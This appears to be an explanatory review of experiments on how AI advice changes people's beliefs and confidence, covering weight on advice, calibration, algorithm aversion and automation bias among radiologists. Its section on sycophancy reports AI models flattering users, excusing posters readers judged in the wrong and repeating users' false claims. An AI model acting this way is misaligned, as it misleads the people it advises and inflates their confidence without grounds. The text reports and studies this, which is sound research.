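# How AI Advice Changes What People Believe and How Sure They Are

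## What the experiments measure: belief, confidence and the use of advice

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language, and a chatbot is an LLM set up for conversation. People now ask chatbots about facts, politics and quarrels with friends, and doctors consult other AI systems that classify medical images. Psychologists and computer scientists run experiments on how this advice affects the people who receive it. Much of their method comes from older research on how people use each other's advice.

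Advice can change what a person believes, how confident she is, and how accurate she is, but these do not have to change together. Confidence here means how likely a person thinks it is that her answer or opinion is right. Suppose someone thinks a river is 900 km long when its true length is 850 km. If a chatbot agrees with her, she may become more confident without changing her estimate. If it instead suggests 1,200 km and she adopts that figure, her belief changes and becomes less accurate.

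### The two main designs

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In a judge-advisor experiment, which Sniezek and Buckley described in 1995, a person (the "judge") gives an answer, sees advice, and then gives a final answer. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 223 dermatologists. Each doctor looked at 24 pictures of skin lesions and rated each one on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). An AI rating then appeared beside the doctor's own, and the doctor could move the slider. The researchers had made the AI wrong on 5 of the 24 pictures. They told the doctors that it was right about 80% of the time, but not which pictures it would get wrong.

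Because each lesion has a correct answer, the researchers could sort the doctors' mistakes into two kinds. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. In 569 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctors gave up their correct answer in 82 of them (14%). Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. In 1,384 cases the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the doctors stayed wrong in 1,245 of them (90%). These doctors therefore erred mostly by under-reliance, and their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average. The scoring slightly overstates how much they resisted the advice, though, because ratings in the middle of the slider counted as wrong whether the lesion was malignant or benign. A doctor who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion had moved far towards the AI's answer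 but was still counted as having stayed wrong.

The other design is the pre-and-post opinion survey. People rate how strongly they agree with a statement, talk with a chatbot that researchers have instructed to argue for a position, and then rate the statement again. Researchers measure the change in the rating, for example from 60 to 68 on a 100-point scale. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, describe this as the typical approach in research on AI persuasion. Political and moral statements often have no agreed correct answer, and in those cases researchers can't tell whether the change made people's opinions more accurate.

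Some experiments also report attitude extremity, which is how far an opinion lies from the midpoint of the scale. On a scale with a midpoint of 50, moves from 60 to 68 and from 40 to 48 are both shifts of 8 points, but the first raises extremity from 10 to 18 and the second lowers it from 10 to 2. Neither shift nor extremity measures how sure the person is. Someone can hold a moderate opinion with complete certainty, so researchers have to ask about confidence separately.

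### Weight on advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually express the use of advice as a fraction:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 100, receives the advice 140, and settles on 112. She has moved 12 of the 40 units towards the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

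Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, put the average shift toward advice in most studies at 0.2 to 0.3 of the full distance. An average of 0.3 may describe hardly anyone, because it can come from three people adopting the advice outright and seven ignoring it, as well as from ten people each moving 30% of the way. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model declining, adopting and compromising as separate responses.

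The formula also doesn't work well in some cases. If the advice is 101 and the person goes from 100 to 103, the weight is 3, and if the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight: 92 instead of 112 in the example above gives −0.2. Researchers trim such values in different ways. Küper and colleagues cut them off at −1 and 1, while Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, set every negative weight to 0. The two rules could give different averages for the same answers.

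Schultze and colleagues also found that advice can have an effect even when its weight is 0. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated the flying distances between European capitals. The students believed that their advice came from a skilled earlier participant, but a computer generated it by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by 5% to 75%. When the advice was closest to their first estimate, students kept that estimate about 80% of the time, which counts as a weight of 0. Their confidence also rose the most with this advice. The gain shrank as the advice got further away and disappeared at a difference of about 35 to 40%. The extra confidence was unjustified, because advice generated from a student's own estimate gave no new information about the distance.

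### How much weight the advice deserves

To judge whether someone gives advice too little or too much weight, researchers need to know the best weight. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive it for a simple case in which the person's estimate and the advice are both unbiased, meaning that neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The best weight on the advice is then the person's error variance (the average squared error) divided by the sum of both error variances.

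Say the person's errors have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 20 and the AI's have one of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, and the best weight on the AI is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. If w is the weight on the AI, the final estimate has an error variance of (1 − w)² × 400 + w² × 100, which gives these results:

| Weight on the AI | Error variance | Standard deviation of the error |
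|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 |

A person who gives the AI's estimate the usual weight of 0.3 does much better than one who ignores it, but misses a good part of the possible gain. Copying the AI's estimate is slightly worse than the best mixture of the two, because the person's own estimate, though weaker, still carries some information.

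People rarely know the two variances, and researchers often don't either. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out that equal weighting is correct only when the two sources are equally reliable, and that advice from a random number generator deserves no weight at all. A weight of 0.3 can be far too low for a good AI and too high for a bad one. Researchers speak of algorithm aversion when people give an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good or worse human advice, and of algorithm appreciation when people give advice more weight because they are told it comes from an algorithm. Both terms compare sources, so neither implies that the weight was wrong for the task.

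The assumption of independent errors fails when a chatbot has seen the user's guess and leans towards it, because its answer then repeats part of the user's error. In that case, the formula overstates how much the answer can improve the user's estimate. If the chatbot simply copies the guess, giving its answer any weight leaves the estimate unchanged.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. Overconfidence is confidence higher than accuracy warrants. Jones and colleagues tested their questions in advance on 90 students, who chose between two answers to each of 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. The students were right 47% of the time, but their confidence averaged 64.3%, about 17 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

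However, the researchers had picked questions that people would find hard, and difficulty affects the results. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three kinds of overconfidence. A student who gets 3 questions right on a 10-question quiz but believes she got 5 has overestimated her performance. If she also believes that she came top of the class when half of it did better, she has overrated herself against others. The third kind, excessive precision, is being too certain that an estimate is accurate, and it takes many judgements to detect. If 100 students each give a range that they are 90% sure contains their own score, but only 50 of the ranges do, the students are too precise, even if their guesses are on average neither too high nor too low.

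These forms of overconfidence do not rise and fall together. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy also warn that asking for confidence question by question, as many experiments do, mixes overestimation with excessive precision, because being too sure of one answer is an instance of both.

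People can become more confident and less overconfident at the same time. Suppose they are 60% confident and right half the time before they see an AI's advice, and 80% confident and right 78% of the time afterwards. Their confidence has risen by 20 points, but their overconfidence has fallen from 10 points to 2. The person in the table above who gives the AI a weight of 0.8 cuts her typical error by more than half, so she ought to feel surer. Rising confidence is a problem when accuracy does not rise as much. Nobody can compare the two for a political opinion with no agreed correct answer, so greater certainty after a chat is not in itself evidence of overconfidence.

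### How much a reply should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A person who thinks a claim 60% likely holds odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, in its favour. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the evidence is agreement from a chatbot that agrees with 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. The ratio is 2, so the person's odds double to 3 to 1, and she should now be 75% confident. Agreement from a second, equally good source would raise the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86% confidence, provided its errors were independent of the first one's, which is very unlikely if she asks the same chatbot again.

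If the chatbot instead agrees with 80% of all claims, true or false, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 60%. But she may not know which sort of chatbot she has. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to analyse a person who reasons correctly but mistakes slanted replies for unslanted ones.

### Agreement, approval and flattery

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user regardless of the merits. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers on it and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts considered it a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed considerably about which behaviours count. Rankings of models can reverse depending on the definition used. Ye and colleagues cite Google's Gemini, which ranked as the most sycophantic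 model tested on a benchmark of whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic on a benchmark of validation in personal advice.

Researchers have studied agreement with a user's claim more than any other behaviour. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement as sycophantic when the model repeats a user's false claim even though it would otherwise have answered differently. A model that agrees with a user who is right is giving a correct answer, so how often a model agrees does not measure sycophancy.

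Approving of a person's conduct is different from agreeing with what the person says. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the model assures her that she did not, it contradicts her claim but approves of her behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models on average told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of the cases.

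Flattery, or excessive praise, can also occur with or without agreement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, judge praise against the quality of what the user wrote and the ability expected of that user. Warm congratulations for adding 5 and 5 would suit a child but would be excessive for a mathematics professor. By this standard, their human raters found excessive praise in 49.6% of OpenAI GPT-5.4's replies on moral reasoning, compared with 2.8% on arithmetic word problems. What counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste. The raters were two of the researchers, and experienced schoolteachers who independently judged a set of replies agreed with them only moderately.

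Users also react differently to these behaviours. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire study, people tend to dislike a fawning manner, like an excited one, and feel neutral about uncritical agreement itself. This makes it harder to interpret experiments in which researchers instruct a chatbot to be "sycophantic". If the chatbot agrees, approves and praises at once, any of the three could have changed the user's beliefs.

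### Compared with whom?

An experiment measures a difference between groups, so the meaning of its result depends on the control group (the participants whose results serve as the comparison). Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show which chatbot changed people's ratings. Suppose the two averages were 5 and 4. If people would have averaged 4 without AI, the sycophantic chatbot caused the whole difference, but if they would have averaged 5, the other chatbot caused it by making people think they were less in the right. The comparison is useful to a company choosing between two ways of training a chatbot, but it doesn't show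 whether a user would be better off not asking one.

To measure the effect of using AI, researchers need to compare results with and without it. The difference includes everything that comes with the chat, such as new information and a few extra minutes of thinking about the problem. A control group that chats with an AI about something unrelated removes the effect of having a conversation. Küper and colleagues compared each dermatologist's final answer with the same doctor's unaided one, which removes differences between doctors. But no doctors took a second look at the pictures without the AI, so some of the small gain in accuracy might have come from looking twice.

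Batista and Griffiths show how much the choice of comparison group can matter. Their participants had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 (the answer was "even numbers") while a chatbot supplied further examples. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% found the rule. With a chatbot instructed to pick examples that fitted the participant's current guess, 8.4% did. That difference is well within chance, so comparing only these two groups would make the ordinary chatbot look unremarkable. When the examples came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, five times as many as with the ordinary chatbot.

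## When people discount AI advice and when they prefer it

People gave advice too little weight long before any of it came from AI. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) use the term "egocentric discounting" for people's tendency to favour their own opinion over an adviser's, even when the adviser knows as much as they do. Their participants could tell good advice from poor advice but discounted both. According to *Seeking advice*, a study of how people gather estimates from others, egocentric discounting is the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgements.

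*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) measured how much less weight people give advice than they should. Thirty students guessed the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. Each student then saw a guess drawn at random from a pool of earlier students' guesses and gave a final answer, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advisers were slightly more accurate than the students (off by 50 years on average, against 56), so roughly equal weighting would have been sensible. The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each answer, and these weights averaged 0.44.

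Giving the advice too little weight made the students' estimates only slightly less accurate. With the advice, their average error fell from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut it by only another 3 to 6%. Error changes slowly near the best weight, so when the person and the adviser are about equally accurate, even a partial move towards the advice gives most of the benefit. Underweighting does more harm when the adviser is much more accurate, as in the previous section's example of an AI whose typical error was half the person's.

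### Missing reasons or too much self-regard

Yaniv and Kleinberger explain that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. For example, a student who dates the Suez Canal to 1870 knows why she chose that year, but she sees only the adviser's answer, 1830. The competing explanation is that people overestimate their own ability.

Yaniv argues for the first explanation. The better-informed half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the other half gave it 0.33, a difference that a general belief in one's own superiority doesn't readily explain. In a later experiment with 76 people, a computer generated advice by moving each person's own guess a fixed number of years earlier or later. Better-informed people gave this advice a weight of 0.27 to 0.33 when it pointed towards the true date and 0.18 to 0.29 when it pointed away, presumably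 because they remembered something that fitted the helpful advice better.

This evidence supports the first explanation without ruling out the second. People can know roughly how much they know and still consistently overrate themselves. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people weighted opinions more equally, and made more accurate estimates, when they took another person's perspective. Both explanations predict this result, because taking another person's perspective means setting aside both private reasons and pride.

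The two explanations lead to different predictions about chatbots. If people discount advice because it comes without reasons, they should discount a chatbot's advice less when it gives reasons for its answer. This effect should be smaller if people discount advice because they think too highly of their own judgment.

### After people see an algorithm err

Egocentric discounting applies to any adviser, so researchers have to compare an algorithm with a human to find out whether people discount advice more when it comes from a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, made this comparison in five studies, using statistical models rather than modern AI.

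In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how real business students had ranked in their class. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. A second group saw a model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students, with $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

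People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts. Seeing their own errors did not put people off their own forecasts in the same way. Across the five studies, 741 people saw how both the model and a human performed, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even that group was generally less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform.

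Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in a second task, ranking US states by their number of air passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Because some similar earlier experiments had given weaker results, they repeated that study with 1,036 people and found the same effect.

The confidence ratings help explain the choice. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the business-student model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Some of that drop may have been reasonable, because the model missed by about 23 percentiles on average, which is probably more than people expect from something described as sophisticated. But participants' own forecasts missed by about 27, and seeing those errors significantly lowered confidence in the human forecaster in only one of the four studies that tested this.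 After seeing the model's forecasts, people were about equally confident in the model and the human, and most chose to bet on the human.

These studies measured an all-or-nothing choice, not how much weight people put on advice. Someone who would be willing to move 40% of the way towards the model's forecast might still choose her own forecasts if she had to pick one or the other.

### The label "algorithm"

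In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the judge-advisor design and changed only the label on the advice. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Some read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both labels were true, because the algorithm simply averaged the estimates.

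People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from a human. Their confidence also rose more with the algorithm label, by about 9 points on a 100-point scale compared with 4 or 5. The correct answer was 164 pounds, so the people who moved furthest and gained the most confidence also got closer to the truth.

People also gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to advice labelled as human when forecasting where songwould place in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, many of them specialists in judgement and decision making, and asked them to predict the result. On average, the researchers expected people to give 0.14 more weight to the advice labelled as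 human.

People can prefer an algorithm and still underuse it. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one person picked at random from a pool of 314, while the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of all 314. Participants should have given a weight of about 0.5 to advice from one equally good person and close to 1 to the average of 314 people. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but underweighted it by much more.

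### How both results can hold

The simplest difference between these studies is whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues' participants never learned how accurate it was. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups had seen no errors either, and they also leaned towards the model or were indifferent. Aversion appeared in the groups that had seen the model err. Human advisers face a milder version of this problem, since Yaniv and Kleinberger found that they lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. A later section covers how people learn from a longer track record.

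People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose estimate is the alternative. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the air-passenger task without showing them any past results. 88% bet on the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% bet on it over their own. Part of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore people's ordinary tendency to favor their own judgment, known as egocentric discounting. Dietvorst and colleagues saw the same difference between two of their studies, though they warn against reading much into comparisons across experiments.

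The human adviser being compared with the algorithm may also be an expert. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites earlier studies in which people gave experts' forecasts more weight than algorithms'. A preference for a doctor's advice over a computer's is hard to interpret because the doctor's may deserve more weight. Logg and colleagues avoided this problem by attributing the same number to both sources.

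The type of task also matters, but not in a simple way. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, yet their own participants favoured the algorithm even for romantic attraction. This may be because friends know something about the person asking for a recommendation, while nobody in the attraction experiment knew the strangers involved.

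The recipient's expertise also matters. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 people recruited online, on three forecasts and the photograph task. The professionals gave little weight to advice whether or not it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, so they were discounting advice in general rather than showing a dislike of algorithms. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants.

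Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* repeats another suggestion, which fits the evidence poorly, that Logg and colleagues studied decisions made for other people while the aversion studies looked at decisions made for oneself. Participants in the photograph task made their own estimates for their own chance of a prize, and two-thirds of those who could have bet on themselves in the air-passenger task chose the algorithm.

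People who know nothing of an algorithm's record tend to prefer its advice to an unknown person's, but that preference weakens or reverses once they see the algorithm make mistakes, so neither aversion nor appreciation is a general rule. Participants in both sets of experiments got advice from simple statistical tools that they knew from a few sentences of description. LLMs also give reasons, which should lead people to give their advice more weight if Yaniv is right. However, many users have already caught LLMs in errors, which should reduce that weight. The older experiments can't show which effect is larger.

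### Doctors who barely move

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show fairly clearly that doctors under-used advice from medical AI. In Küper and colleagues' dermatology experiment, described in the previous section, doctors gave correct AI ratings more weight than incorrect ones. The difference was statistically significant, but both average weights round to 0.1. Much like Yaniv's students, the doctors had only a slight ability to tell good advice from bad.

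The average weight doctors gave the AI's advice combines very different cases. In 53% of them, the doctor and the AI were both right initially, so the doctor had little reason to change the answer. The effect on accuracy is easier to interpret. Doctors' accuracy rose by 3 percentage points on pictures where the AI was right and fell by 7 where it was wrong. The gains slightly outweighed the losses only because the AI was right on most pictures.

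The doctors who said they trusted the system more were more likely to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong. Trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how much weight doctors gave the advice. More experienced doctors relied on the AI a little less, but the improvement in their accuracy was not significantly different from that of doctors with five years' experience or less.

What people say about AI may also be a weak guide to how well they handle its advice in other jobs. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026) gave 780 employed adults in Türkiye 24 workplace decisions with AI recommendations. Those who handled the recommendations well also tended to do well on tests of reasoning, memory and attention. How well they handled the recommendations was generally less closely linked to what they reported about themselves and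 AI.

Küper and colleagues did not tell any doctors that the same ratings came from a human colleague. The low weights therefore show that the doctors underused the AI, but not that they would have listened more to a person.

### Radiologists and the AI's overlapping evidence

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors combine an AI's predictions with their own judgement. They had 227 radiologists judge the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predicted probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average of five specialists' judgements as the correct answer.

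The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate still. Seeing the AI's predictions shrank the average gap between the radiologists' ratings and the AI's by 18%, but it did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, cut their average error by 4%.

The flat average hid two opposite effects. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and it did harm when its prediction was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a modified version of Bayes' rule to the answers of radiologists who had judged the same cases with and without AI. Written in odds, it is:

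reported odds = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = 1 and d = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists nearly kept the full strength of their own judgement but greatly weakened the AI's. Take a radiologist who thinks a condition 50% likely, and an AI prediction that is 16 times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, she should move to 94%. With b = 0.26 she moves only to 67%. (The exponent is not a weight on advice, so the 0.26 here and the 0.27 in Yaniv's experiment are not comparable.)

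Underweighting can't explain the harm, however. A person who only underweights the AI adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, and Agarwal and colleagues show that in their model such a person always does at least as well with the AI as without it. In the best-fitting version of the model, the radiologists also make a second error. They treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they have already seen, even though both come largely from the same X-ray.

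Treating an AI's prediction as independent evidence can move someone's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts the chance at 60% from the image, and the AI's prediction is 30%. By itself, that prediction is evidence for the condition because it exceeds the 10% base rate. If she treats it as independent of her own reading and applies Bayes' rule in full, she raises her estimate to 85%. But if the AI usually gives high ratings to images that radiologists find suspicious, 30% is a reason to lower her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own probability, while correct use of the information would have lowered it.

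The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and they leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI works. The practical result doesn't depend on the model. Given how radiologists used the predictions, the best arrangement would send most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

### The best weight when errors overlap

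The cost of ignoring overlap is easiest to calculate for numerical estimates. The formula in the previous section assumed that the person's errors and the AI's were independent. If they have a correlation of ρ, and their standard deviations are σₕ for the person and σₐ for the AI, the best weight on the AI is:

w = (σₕ² − ρσₕσₐ) / (σₕ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₕσₐ)

With standard deviations of 20 and 10 and no correlation, the weight on the AI's estimate is 400 / 500 = 0.8, as before. With a correlation of 0.5, it is (400 − 100) / (400 + 100 − 200) = 1, so the person should adopt the AI's estimate. Her own guess still contains information, but the AI's estimate already includes the useful part.

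| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the AI | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error at a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 8.9 | 11.5 |

The weight in the last row is above 1 because the truth probably lies beyond the AI's estimate. At a correlation of 0.8, the person and the AI usually miss on the same side and the person misses by more.

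Treating a person's errors and the AI's as independent is a separate mistake from giving the AI too little weight. A person who works out a weight of 0.8 for the AI's answer, but overlooks a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, is slightly less accurate than if she had copied the AI. She also overestimates her accuracy, expecting a typical error of 8.9 when it is actually 10.6.

The same oversight does more damage when the AI is less accurate than she is. If her typical error is 10, the AI's is 20, and their errors again have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI's advice is 0. If she assumed the errors were independent, she would give it a weight of 0.2. Her typical error would then rise from 10 to 10.6, but she would believe it had fallen to 8.9, so the advice would make her more confident and less accurate.

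## Following wrong AI advice and keeping the error afterwards

The doctors in the previous section mostly gave AI advice too little weight. In other experiments, when the AI was wrong, doctors followed it so often that they got most of those cases wrong. Researchers attribute such errors to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among doctors who used computer support.

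### How automation bias works

A pilot makes an error of commission if she shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire alarm, even though her other instruments look normal. She makes an error of omission if she misses a real fault because no alarm went off. Van Zyl (2026) applies this distinction to clinical work in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. Clinicians make an error of commission when they follow incorrect AI advice despite contradictory information, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the AI did not prompt them.

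Both errors can develop in the same way. The AI's recommendation appears before a doctor has finished examining an image herself, and her attention shifts to the places the AI has marked. If what she sees there seems to fit the recommendation, she stops checking and misses the evidence that the AI was wrong.

Eye-tracking supports the part of this account about attention. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women with and without an AI that scored suspicious regions. With the AI, the radiologists looked at the site of a cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. They were also better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, scoring 0.97 instead of 0.93 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Looking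 less at the rest of the breast is efficient when the AI has marked the right place but risky when the cancer is somewhere else.

Reduced checking can't be the whole explanation, though. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed a wrong AI in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw its advice first. When they read the image first and then saw the advice, they still gave up a correct reading for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34%). In those cases, they must have trusted the AI more than their own judgement.

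Trust in an AI can change how confident people are in a judgement without changing the judgement itself. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their classification of a mammogram, they gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, so they could feel surer without having found anything new in the image.

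### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how often radiologists follow wrong AI advice. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard system for describing breast images and guiding follow-up. The researchers chose a category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

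| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). They overstate how practised the least experienced group was, because these radiologists had been reading mammograms for only about five months on average. When the AI was right, this group did almost as well as colleagues who had read mammograms for more than ten years, and the difference in skill became visible only when the AI was wrong.

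The inexperienced radiologists also erred more in the AI's direction when it suggested too high a category. Their average score on the researchers' measure of this bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Diagnostic Imaging reports in *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* that the inexperienced radiologists typically rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10. Given those beliefs, deferring to the AI was sensible. Their mistake was overrating the AI, which was wrong on nearly a third of the last 40 images.

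Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists read any mammograms without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have classified correctly on their own. A BI-RADS category describes the image and is not a diagnosis, so a wrong category does not necessarily mean a missed cancer.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that includes the missing comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans, with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features. Of 30 readings where the AI made this mistake, inexperienced readers judged 19 unremarkable without the AI but only 7 with its false findings on the screen. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers stayed at 19, whereas even the experts in Dratsch and colleagues'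 study did much worse when the AI was wrong. With so few readers in either experiment, it is hard to say how much protection experience usually gives.

It is also unclear how much the effect depends on the adviser being a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be people's general difficulty in recognising bad advice.

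### Missing what the AI did not flag

Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw a suggestion for every image. Many screening systems instead mark only suspicious spots, so a cancer that the AI misses is left unmarked. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how such misses affect readers. Ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI, and six weeks later examined the same cases with a commercial AI system while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 of them and marked a false finding in another 14.

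For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 compared with 0.47), which suggests they searched less thoroughly.

When the AI had wrongly marked something on a healthy case, the readers did better with the AI than without it, correctly clearing 39% of these cases instead of 21%. This may be because a mark prompts readers to look more closely, which can show them that the spot is harmless, while a missing mark gives them nothing to check.

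The order of the two rounds could also explain the result. All the readers worked without AI first, and if they had become more reluctant to call anything suspicious by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers could have ruled this out by having half the readers start with the AI.

### Doctors using ChatGPT

An LLM gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, often with reasons, and a doctor who wants to check it has to work through much of the case herself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this situation in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and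 ordinary medical resources whenever they wished.

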